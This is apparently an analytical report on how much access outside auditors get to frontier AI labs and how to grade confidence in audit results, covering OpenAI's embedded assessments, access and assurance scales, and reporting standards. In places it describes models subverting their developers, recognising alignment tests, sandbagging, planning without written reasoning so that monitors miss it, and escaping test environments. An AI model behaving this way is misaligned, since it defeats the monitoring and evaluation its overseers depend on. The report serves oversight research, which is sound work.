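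In September, as public concern grew after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host a permanent outside review team with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, answered with a public letter. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports the forum's conditions: the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as an internal assessor, a direct line to the board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation. The forum also asked each company to admit several evaluators with different specialities. Evaluation groups stand to benefit from these terms, but the computer scientists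 Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell also signed the letter.

### What OpenAI agreed to share

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. Depending on the task, its general list of what assessors may receive includes checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation and conversations with staff, but the individual agreements are narrower.

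| Organisation | What it will examine | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training changes, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
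| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their full reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | Problems that arise during training | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software |

METR may set its own priorities within the chosen run. There is a preliminary agreement for a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, instead produces findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. Goodfire's findings may make the models safer, but the public should not count them as an independent check on what OpenAI reports.

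Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Apollo can therefore use an engineer's remark to decide where to look, but cannot base a published finding on that remark alone. Readers will also find a refusal hard to interpret, because OpenAI might decline to confirm a statement that is false, confidential, or true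 but embarrassing.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the agreements. The assessment by Transluce, a non-profit research group, runs for six weeks from early December and includes at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce, and the staff who take part need OpenAI's approval. Transluce can request more access and will publish which requests OpenAI granted or refused. It may not publish results about internal-only models, but the full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

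Unlike METR's in June, these terms let the assessors describe their own restrictions, which is an important advantage for readers. A reader who learns that OpenAI removed the evidence for a particular conclusion can discount that conclusion. Without such a notice, the reader has to allow for omissions anywhere.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence before continuing to build more advanced models. The claims concern "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it or its successors. The access column below applies Charnock and colleagues' list of kinds of evidence to these claims.

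| Claim | Access an assessor would need | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training tasks and scoring rules, checkpoints with their reasoning, records of changes during training | A sample misses a rare faulty task |
| Strong tests find no tendency to subversion | The model and its checkpoints, full reasoning, ample computing, ideally activations and fine-tuning | The model recognises the tests |
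| Models never attempted subversion in internal use | Agent logs, figures for monitoring coverage, flagged cases, incident reports | Records are incomplete or false |
| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | Working monitors, planted cases of misbehaviour, records of whether training rewarded particular reasoning | The model plans without writing anything down |

Someone with just a customer account can gather evidence only on part of the second claim. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol let it gather more evidence on that claim, but gave it no independent way to check the other three.

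The claims also depend on one another. A clean record of internal use supports the third claim only if the fourth is true and monitors would have caught an attempt. The fourth depends partly on the first, because training that rewards innocent-looking reasoning makes the monitors less reliable. An assessor who checks the third claim from logs alone can confirm only that nobody recorded an attempt.

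OpenAI's description of the first stage of Apollo's work covers much of what the first claim requires, including checkpoints, training data and records of changes made during training. It also mentions monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, which are relevant to the third and fourth claims. It does not specify whether the testing tools include activations or fine-tuning, which Apollo had previously asked for to counter test recognition. The description also uses the word "selected", and if OpenAI chooses which checkpoints and data are relevant, a clean result on the first claim applies only to those.

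### Security and confidentiality

Companies have security and commercial reasons to limit access. Outside evaluators who connect remotely need login credentials, which attackers can steal. Charnock and colleagues warn that an intruder with such access might copy the weights, remove safety controls or insert a backdoor, and that the danger is greatest for white-box and grey-box connections. Evaluators on site may also overhear trade secrets or learn how engineers solve problems, and could take that knowledge to a competitor.

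Having evaluators work on site addresses much of the security concern. They can use a company laptop in a supervised room, so nothing sensitive has to leave the building. Inspectors of banks and nuclear plants already work under comparable rules. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must also wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Security is therefore a stronger argument for controlling where and how evaluators work than for withholding evidence from them.

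Legal risk is harder to remove. A court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI company might likewise have to disclose what its evaluators wrote. While assessments remain voluntary, only the companies that agree to them take on this risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a contract could let a developer withdraw before publication. That might persuade more companies to take part, but it would make published results less informative, since companies could withdraw whenever the findings were bad.

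OpenAI also argues that embedded evaluations are new. It told NPR that no standards yet exist for them and that it expects to deepen the arrangements (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Lama Ahmad, its head of frontier assurance, described the access as deep and said it covers some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

Critics compare the agreements with what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.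 That is enough for getting technical explanations, but it would not help an employee who wanted to raise a concern without the company knowing.

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz says the same of the whole programme, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. The criticism is that OpenAI has broken, or not yet fulfilled, a promise. The coming reports could still be useful, since METR could learn a great deal about one training run without reading Slack. But the assessors will have little chance of finding problems outside their assigned areas, so the reports cannot support broad claims about how OpenAI behaves.

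Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get the same access as staff who do similar work, and that a developer who refuses a request give a specific reason. They also prefer a continuous presence to a fixed visit, because monitoring systems change so often that findings soon go out of date. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even good access may achieve little without enough resources or influence. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack took six days on site instead of the planned two and used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis, but the investigators still could not query the model involved.

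### The White House accord

Six companies have also made commitments to the US government. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord in September 2026, at first without deadlines. On 3 December the White House published dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| What each company has promised | By the end of |
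|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying | January 2027 |

The commitments are voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for independent evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of keeping the accord, so the first deadline may require little more from the company. None of the dated commitments specifies what an auditor may see or publish, so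 a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who gets no more access than METR had to GPT-5.6 Sol.

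## Scales that grade access and confidence

A published grade could help readers of an auditor's report judge how far to trust its conclusions. Two papers from January 2026 propose scales for this. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on external access, grade the access that a developer gives an evaluator, while *Frontier AI Auditing* grades how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. Security engineers and medical researchers have used comparable scales for decades, and the medical scale includes a rule for lowering confidence when a study's conditions differ from the reader's own.

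### AL1 to AL3: what the developer provides

Charnock and colleagues' three access levels cover what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the evaluator has. Each level adds to the one before.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, training checkpoints, a "helpful-only" version, written reasoning, the ability to switch filters off | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, the design and performance of safety filters | At least 20 business days |
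| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, output probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, the filters' responses | Tool configurations, sampling settings, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom measure of error, the filters themselves | A breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

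They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models with a significant jump in ability, and AL3 when a decision to deploy depends on the result.

A developer can provide different levels of access in different columns, such as AL3 access to the model with AL1 information. Charnock and colleagues warn that one kind of access rarely replaces another, so a single overall label can hide a low level in one column. For example, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had about a week, which fell short of AL1 on time regardless of what other access they received. The time column measures how long access lasts, not how early in development it begins.

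Some access arrangements fit no level. Charnock and colleagues classify reading some activations as grey-box access, but their list for AL2 omits activations, which appear only at AL3, along with gradients. An evaluator who can read activations but not compute gradients has more access than AL2, enough to use a probe, but less than AL3.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Charnock and colleagues designed their levels partly to interpret the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). Its safety chapter applies to models that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make biological weapons. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such models before release.

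The evaluators must get "adequate" access, including, as appropriate, activations, gradients, output scores, written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant training data, test sets and past results. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission, and it must describe the access it gave them in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. After release, independent evaluators should have free access to the most capable version on sale and to the version of it with the fewest safeguards. The company normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

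Under the Code, a company can skip outside evaluation before release if its model is no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment, or if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This requirement is an access discount in a regulatory document, but the Code doesn't say how large the discount should be.

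Charnock and colleagues say the Code allows three standards of "appropriate" practice. They match best practice to AL1, the state of the art to AL2, and more innovative methods to AL3. They reason that companies had already let outsiders fine-tune models and see output probabilities, but no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model.

The mapping is doubtful at both ends. Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the minimum under the Code. But according to one of the Code's recitals, the statements of principle that precede its commitments, companies will often need at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. On Charnock and colleagues' mapping, that makes AL2 the usual expectation. At the upper end, the Code includes activations and gradients among its examples of adequate access, but the mapping places both beyond the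 state of the art. The state of the art has probably also moved since January. Apollo Research argued in May that state-of-the-art assurance now needs white-box access, and OpenAI's November agreements give one organisation access to model internals. Charnock and colleagues expected their levels to need revision and acknowledged that the Code is open to interpretation.

Companies may sign the Code to help them meet their binding duties under the AI Act, or they may show compliance in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission is due to start enforcing them a year later. The Code's own text denies that following it is "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and the Act reserves the formal presumption of compliance for European technical standards.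 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the Code's standing when it writes that signatories enjoy a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply. If a developer states that its evaluators had "appropriate access under the Code", that is the developer's reading of the Code, not a regulator's finding.

### AI Assurance Levels: how much an auditor can rule out

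The AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* grade confidence in a conclusion, whether or not it is favourable. For example, an auditor could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Access | Duration | Scope | Resistance to deception by the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions, written reasoning, output scores, written statements from the company | A few weeks to a few months | One system and the decisions about it | Almost none, because the auditor largely trusts the company's statements |
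| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of training logs and data, incident records, staff interviews | Months at least | One or more systems and the company's wider practices | Catches cherry-picked results and neglected policies, but not sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, training data, computing records, internal messages about safety | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Catches most concealment, unless someone has compromised the monitoring or several parties collude |
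| AAL-4, very high | Full access, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Continuous | The whole company, including its hardware | Withstands a determained, well-funded attempt to cheat, except by wholly new techniques |

The scale is meant to rule out what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor's correct findings about one part of a company don't hold for the company as a whole. An auditor might test a well-behaved flagship model while a customer uses a riskier fine-tuned version. The company might loosen a filter after the audit, or leave its weights poorly protected behind a secure public interface. Each higher level of the scale allows fewer of these errors.

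In January 2026 the paper placed the best current practice at AAL-1 and cited METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as one of the first examples. Most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. The paper forecast that AAL-2 would become achievable in early to mid-2026, and that AAL-3 would be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. It roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. OpenAI's November agreements meet some AAL-2 conditions, such as access to checkpoints over several months, but each is too narrow in subject to count as an AAL-2 audit of the company.

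AL1 and AAL-1 have similar names but describe different levels of access. AAL-1 includes output scores, which Charnock and colleagues include only from AL2 upwards.

Auditors can also reach different kinds of conclusions at each level. The paper's example for AAL-1 is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks. Its example for AAL-3 is that computing records reveal no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. The AAL-3 conclusion concerns whether the company is hiding something. It doesn't answer the hospital's question about backdoors, because an honest company could have a backdoored model and no method that finds the backdoor. According to the paper, weaknesses nobody in the industry knows about remain possible at AAL-3. A high level therefore protects better against a deceptive company than against a deceptive model.

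### Common Criteria: more design evidence at each step

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products such as smart cards and firewalls. The vendor writes a "security target" that states what the product protects, the threats it should resist and the conditions it assumes. An approved laboratory then checks the product against that document at one of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels.

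| Level | Main design evidence added |
|---|---|
| EAL1 | A description of the product's security functions |
| EAL2 | A basic design and records of the vendor's own tests |
| EAL3 | A fuller design and controls on the development site |
| EAL4 | A design of each module, with source code |
| EAL5 | Descriptions in a semi-formal notation with fixed rules |
| EAL6 | A formal model of the security policy, with all the code mapped to the design |
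| EAL7 | A formal, mathematical specification and design |

The laboratory's attacks also become more demanding at higher levels. At EAL1, the laboratory searches for publicly known weaknesses, and at the top two levels it simulates a highly capable attacker.

The EAL number shows how closely the laboratory checked the vendor's claims, not how ambitious those claims were. Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned an EAL4 certificate in 2002 against requirements that assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent. People connected it to the internet, where many users are hostile, and Microsoft kept patching serious flaws. The certificate was accurate, but a buyer who saw only "EAL4" could easily misread it. In 2014, the countries that accept one another's certificates limited automatic recognition mostly to EAL2 and below, or to shared requirements written for a particular type of product. This shifted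 weight from the level to the content of the claim.

AI auditors could adopt the security target, but only part of the EAL scale. From EAL4 upwards, an evaluator can compare a product's design with the code that implements it. A neural network's weights come from training, so no engineer can supply a design that explains what each one does. Auditors could ask for design evidence about a developer's filters, access controls and monitoring software, but they have to rely on experiments for the model itself.

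### GRADE and indirect evidence

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a widely used system for rating medical evidence. Reviewers rate their confidence in a treatment's estimated effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies normally start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five problems: bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, unpublished studies and indirectness. They lower it by one level for a serious problem and by two for a very serious one.

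Evidence is direct when studies compare the treatments the reader is choosing between, in the patients the reader cares about, and measure outcomes that matter to those patients. It can be indirect in four ways, each with a rough counterpart in AI safety.

| Source of indirectness | In medicine | In AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Trials enrolled adults, but the question concerns children | Researchers tested models with planted flaws, but the question concerns a commercial model |
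| Treatment | Specialist surgeons operated, but the question concerns a small hospital | Researchers used the weights, but the auditor has only queries |
| Outcome | The trial measured bone density instead of fractures | The test measured a benchmark score instead of harm in use |
| Comparison | Two drugs each beat a placebo, but nobody compared them directly | Two detectors did well on different sets of models |

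Missing access belongs mainly in the treatment row, because the method the researchers tested differs from the one the auditor can carry out, much as an operation performed by a specialist team differs from the same operation performed elsewhere.

In guidance from 2011, Gordon Guyatt and colleagues tell reviewers not to lower the rating for a difference between the study's patients and the reader's unless they have a compelling reason to expect a substantially different effect. Their example is the antiviral treatment of bird flu. Good randomised trials existed, but only for seasonal flu. An expert panel judged that the bird flu virus might respond much less to the drugs, so it lowered the rating of the evidence by two levels, from high to low. The World Health Organization's panel decided separately what to recommend, and it still strongly recommended the drug oseltamivir because bird flu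 killed so many patients.

An indirect measure can mislead even when it seems closely related to what matters. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. A randomised trial then found that patients taking two of them, encainide and flecainide, died more than twice as often as patients taking a placebo. A model's score on an alignment test is also an indirect measure and could mislead in the same way.

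GRADE needs two changes before it can handle access. Its high bar for lowering a rating makes sense in medicine because human bodies have so much in common. Safety methods have been less dependable, as Che and colleagues found when they compared prompt attacks with model tampering attacks, so anyone who claims missing access makes no difference should have to show it. The scale also needs a grade below "very low", because a method that an auditor cannot run gives that auditor no evidence.

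### A procedure for discounting a result

A reader with less access can't use any one of these scales to determine how far to trust a particular result, but parts of them can be combined into the procedure below, which is meant for that purpose. The procedure is new. No standards body has adopted it, and nobody has measured how often two readers using it would reach the same grade.

1. **State the claim.** Write down which system and behaviour it covers and under what conditions, as in a security target. Note whether it reports a flaw, reports finding none, or says that a method works.
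2. **List the access used.** Charnock and colleagues' headings cover the model, information and time. Add whatever the researchers knew beforehand, such as a trigger, and whatever they could change.
3. **Mark what the intended auditor lacks.** This requires naming the auditor. Ignore anything the method didn't use.
4. **Look for a repeat without the missing items.** If somebody has done one, use its result in place of the original.
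5. **Lower the grade or narrow the claim.**

A result starts at high if the method has reliably caught the same kind of flaw in similar models, with a known false alarm rate. As in GRADE, it loses a level for each other serious weakness, such as having too few test models, and the reader should not count the same weakness twice. The reader then adjusts for access:

| What is known about the missing item | Change to the grade |
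|---|---|
| The method worked equally well without it | None |
| A substitute worked, but less well | Down one level |
| The method could run without it, but nobody has tried | Down two levels, to no lower than very low |
| The method cannot run without it, and no substitute exists | No support |

The steps are conventions, not measurements. A reader with usable error rates should put them into the Bayes formula instead.

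The access adjustment doesn't apply to a flaw that somebody has reproduced, or to a defence that withstood an attacker with more access than real attackers have.

Narrowing a claim is often more useful than lowering its confidence grade. After an audit that relied on queries, "This model has no backdoor" may deserve only very low confidence, while the narrower claim "20,000 ordinary prompts produced nothing harmful" may deserve high confidence. Lowering the grade is better when someone has to make a decision that depends on the broad claim.

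### An audit statement from start to finish

Suppose the developer of a fictional chatbot called Larch announces, "An independent evaluation with AL2 access confirmed that Larch does not conceal dangerous biological knowledge." An insurer is deciding whether to cover a business that uses Larch. The insurer plans to have a consultant check each new version through a customer account.

According to their report, the evaluators worked for 20 business days on a helpful-only version of Larch. They fine-tuned it on 16 correct answers from a public test of hazardous biology, and its score rose from 41% to 44%. They had first tried this method on three open models that other researchers had trained to hide their knowledge, and it exposed all three. Carefully written prompts, without fine-tuning, exposed one. Neither approach flagged any model in a large set of sound models.

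The announcement reports that the evaluators found no concealment. This claim covers all dangerous biological knowledge in every version of Larch, but the evaluators examined only one version with one test. The insurer needs answers to two narrower questions: whether that version hid knowledge that the test covers, and whether the consultant could detect concealment in later versions.

The method needed access to fine-tuning, the helpful-only version of the model, and a set of correct answers. Under AL2, the evaluators also had output probabilities and details of the developer's internal tests, but they used neither, so the label gets no extra credit for them.

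The insurer relies on the evaluators for the version already tested, and they had everything the method required. It relies on the consultant for later versions, but the consultant can only download the public test and can't fine-tune the model or use a version that answers every question.

The prompting trial suggests that, without fine-tuning, the consultant could catch roughly one in three concealing models. Nobody has tried the prompts on a version that refuses questions about biology.

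Confidence in the first narrower claim, that the tested version hid little of what the test covers, starts at high. It drops one level because the evidence for the detection rate comes from only three models. Catching all three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, on a one-sided 95% bound. Confidence drops another level because concealment that researchers plant by direct training may be easier to undo than concealment that arises on its own. The final grade is low confidence, with nothing deducted for access.

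The consultant's future checks start from the same low grade because they have the same two weaknesses. They drop another level, to very low, because the substitute for fine-tuning worked less well. The refusals are another reason for doubt, but the grade can fall further only if the consultant can't run the check at all.

The insurer could rewrite the announcement as follows: "After fine-tuning, one version of Larch gained three points on one biology test. We have low confidence that it was hiding little of the ability the test measures, and very low confidence that our consultant could detect concealment in later versions."

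The insurer can also use the exercise to decide what to ask for. If the developer let the consultant fine-tune a helpful-only copy of each new version, the grade for the later checks would rise from very low to low. If the evaluators tried their method on 20 concealing models and caught them all, the lower bound on the detection rate would rise from 37% to 86%, which would remove the deduction for small numbers. A government laboratory that already had fine-tuning access and a helpful-only copy would give the later checks a low grade, rather than very low, after reading the same report.

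### "Access is not evidence"

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, published in September 2026, soon after the leading companies promised to admit outside evaluators, is about how to make the results useful. The title is a fair objection to any scale that grades access alone, because an evaluator can have every item on the AL3 list and use it badly. In AuditBench, for example, honesty steering made the investigator less successful. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider doubts about the state of evaluation science and the independence of the field.

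Access still limits what evidence an auditor can obtain. Holz points out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had broken out of their test environments, nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened. Outsiders had no records to examine, so better methods would not have helped them. A low access level is therefore a good reason to doubt a broad claim. Under the procedure above, missing items can lower a grade, but unused items cannot raise it, because a high access level is no reason to believe such a claim.

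*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. Such a refusal is reasonable evidence about the company's openness but weaker evidence about the model, since a company may refuse everyone out of caution or habit.

### When a level becomes a badge

A short label such as "AAL-2 audited" is useful to companies, but readers may take it as a verdict on safety, as some buyers did with EAL4. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". A company could choose the easiest system to audit, meet every condition for the level and advertise the result as if it covered the whole business.

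A standard can also give credibility to an evaluator who has not earned it. Bak-Coleman (2026) makes this criticism of AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't deal with an evaluator who softens a report in the hope of being invited back. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for full editorial control and rules out any payment or reward that depends on the findings. Those conditions would prevent an explicit bargain but would do less about an unspoken hope of future access, which companies control as long as evaluation is voluntary.

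*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that each certificate name the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it covers, and that it lapse or drop a level when any of these changes materially. It also proposes a separate body that would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. These measures would make an outdated or carelessly issued certificate easier to challenge, but a company could still quote the level without its conditions.

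Grading each claim separately produces several grades from one audit, so the company has no single level to advertise. In the Larch example, the same evaluation supports one claim with low confidence and another with very low confidence. Separate grades also make quick comparisons harder for buyers, who would have to read ten sets of claims to compare ten products.

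## What a report must disclose so that readers can discount it

Readers can discount a result only if they know what access the evaluators had. Suppose the hospital's vendor announces that independent evaluators found no backdoor, but doesn't say whether they could run a scanner on the model's files. With a 10% prior, the remaining risk could again be anywhere from 1.3% to 10%.

Researchers who study evaluations have the same difficulty. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) worked from public documents, which did not include the contracts between evaluators and developers, so it had to judge access and independence from indirect signs. It warns that "not documented" in its results means only that something was not reported, and that it may still have happened.

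### What the standards ask for

Several groups have published standards or guidance for evaluators and their reports. All of it is voluntary.

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's access, independence and openness, and evaluators complete a checklist to show that they met these conditions. For example, the company under evaluation must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, so the people who have to follow it largely wrote it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites Version 1, updated on 4 December 2025.

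A correct answer on such a checklist can still omit information readers need. One question asks whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman points to METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which answered "No" although one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. Readers could learn about the talks from METR's own list of disclosures, which is Bak-Coleman's source, but not from the checklist answer. A yes-or-no question about whether access was adequate would have the same weakness, because access that is adequate for one method can be useless for another. The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter asked evaluators for more, including openness about the nature of their access and the terms of the evaluation.

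*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template that evaluators can publish separately or build into an existing report. The template covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, their access and resources, the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Its questions about access are the most detailed in any of these standards, and cover whether the auditor had black-box, grey-box or white-box access, which documents the auditor received, and anything the developer withheld.

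*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for the model reports that developers publish alongside new models. Version 1 has 28 criteria and covers question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological knowledge. The criteria apply to the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the tests.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) asks evaluators to state what kind of claim they are testing, which system they tested, how much computing they used and how they checked that the result was valid. OpenAI hopes to influence national and international standards, which would also cover OpenAI itself.

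The table compares the main checklists of the three documents that go into most detail about reporting.

| Fact | Audit Cards | STREAM | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards on or off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether evaluators could read the model's reasoning | Not by name | Not by name | Not by name |
| Whether they could fine-tune it | Not by name | Only as part of elicitation | Only as part of elicitation |
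| Internal information they received | Yes | No | No |
| Time they had | Yes | Only the time for interpreting results before release | Only the model's running time |
| Limits on publication | Yes, including confidentiality agreements and redactions | No | No |
| Access someone else would need to repeat the work | No | No | No |

An answer of "white-box" in Audit Cards would still leave the reader unsure about fine-tuning, because authors use the label differently.

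Reports should also state whether evaluators could read the model's reasoning, because test scores alone can be more reassuring than scores and reasoning together. In an example from OpenAI's own document, Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high test scores might lead its developers to remove its abilities or block its release. The model answered every question correctly in two versions of the test, so its answers showed no sandbagging. Apollo could also read the reasoning, and in 52% of these cases it found at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test. The figure was 0% when Apollo removed the incentive to underperform.

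NIST, the US government's standards institute, has no equivalent list in its plan for a general standard. NIST's *Outline* puts specific test methods in an appendix because they vary widely and some are immature. The access a result depends on varies with the method, so a standard organised this way would need detailed appendices before evaluators could use it to decide what to disclose about access. NIST also published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models in January 2026. In July, an international network of government bodies that includes the United States issued best practices on automated evaluation (NAAIMES (2026)). Such tests usually send a model a fixed set of questions and score the answers by program, so they seldom need more than black-box access. Guidance on them will be of limited help to someone reporting a white-box audit.

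### How often reports disclose these facts

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. Only seven (35%) gave any details of access or resources, and all seven received the score for minimal information. Resources here include computing power and time, so the share that described access to the model may be even lower. Outside evaluators did only slightly better than developers, with three of their seven reports giving some details, compared with four of the developers' 13.

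Three of the 20 reports (15%) described how the auditors were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and even those descriptions were mostly about the people hired for human comparison scores. None stated what changes to the model or its use would make the results out of date.

Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, guidelines and company policies. Only two called for evaluators to report their access and resources: the *International AI Safety Report* and the EU's AI Act, read together with a draft of the Code of Practice. None of the six company policies did.

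Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, assessed three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM criteria, which they had helped to write. They chose the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. Even so, seven of the 23 criteria (30%) were not met by any report for any test, including the one for a full account of the elicitation methods. Eight (35%) were fully met by at least one report. Disclosure also varied within the o3 report, which at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory knowledge but only 8 of 22 for another.

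One of their examples shows that a seemingly small detail, the question format, can change a test's result. OpenAI tested o3 on questions about fixing failed virology experiments, with one correct answer each. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, which suggested no progress. The test's makers later ran the harder version they recommend, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and the makers had not yet published their recommendation, but readers also needed to know that the easier version might hide a difference between the models.

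Both studies are now old for this field, and neither used a random sample. Some later reports are much better. For example, METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol listed what OpenAI had provided and described OpenAI's right to approve the text. No newer count shows how typical this level of disclosure is.

### Access received and access needed

Audit Cards includes direct questions about the auditor's access, but STREAM and OpenAI's list mostly cover the system under test. A developer could complete either of the latter two without disclosing that an outside evaluator had only a week.

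Papers on backdoor detection also often state what the defender has. Hughes and colleagues, for example, stated that their defender had access to the weights but no training data. Such statements tend to leave out knowledge that entered at a later step. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to their own list of candidates, and Kumar used labels to choose the best of thousands of features. Both papers describe these steps, but a reader has to notice them in the account of the method and work out that an auditor couldn't repeat them. It is unknown how common this is, because Staufer and colleagues sampled only evaluation reports, not research papers on methods.

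The more consistent gap is that none of the three checklists covers what access another person would need to get the same result. The access an evaluator received can be a poor guide to this. In the Larch example, the evaluators had output probabilities but never used them, so a reader who treated everything on their access list as necessary would discount the result too much. A reader could also discount a result too little. AuditBench's best tools count as black-box, but they need control over formatting that many commercial services don't allow.

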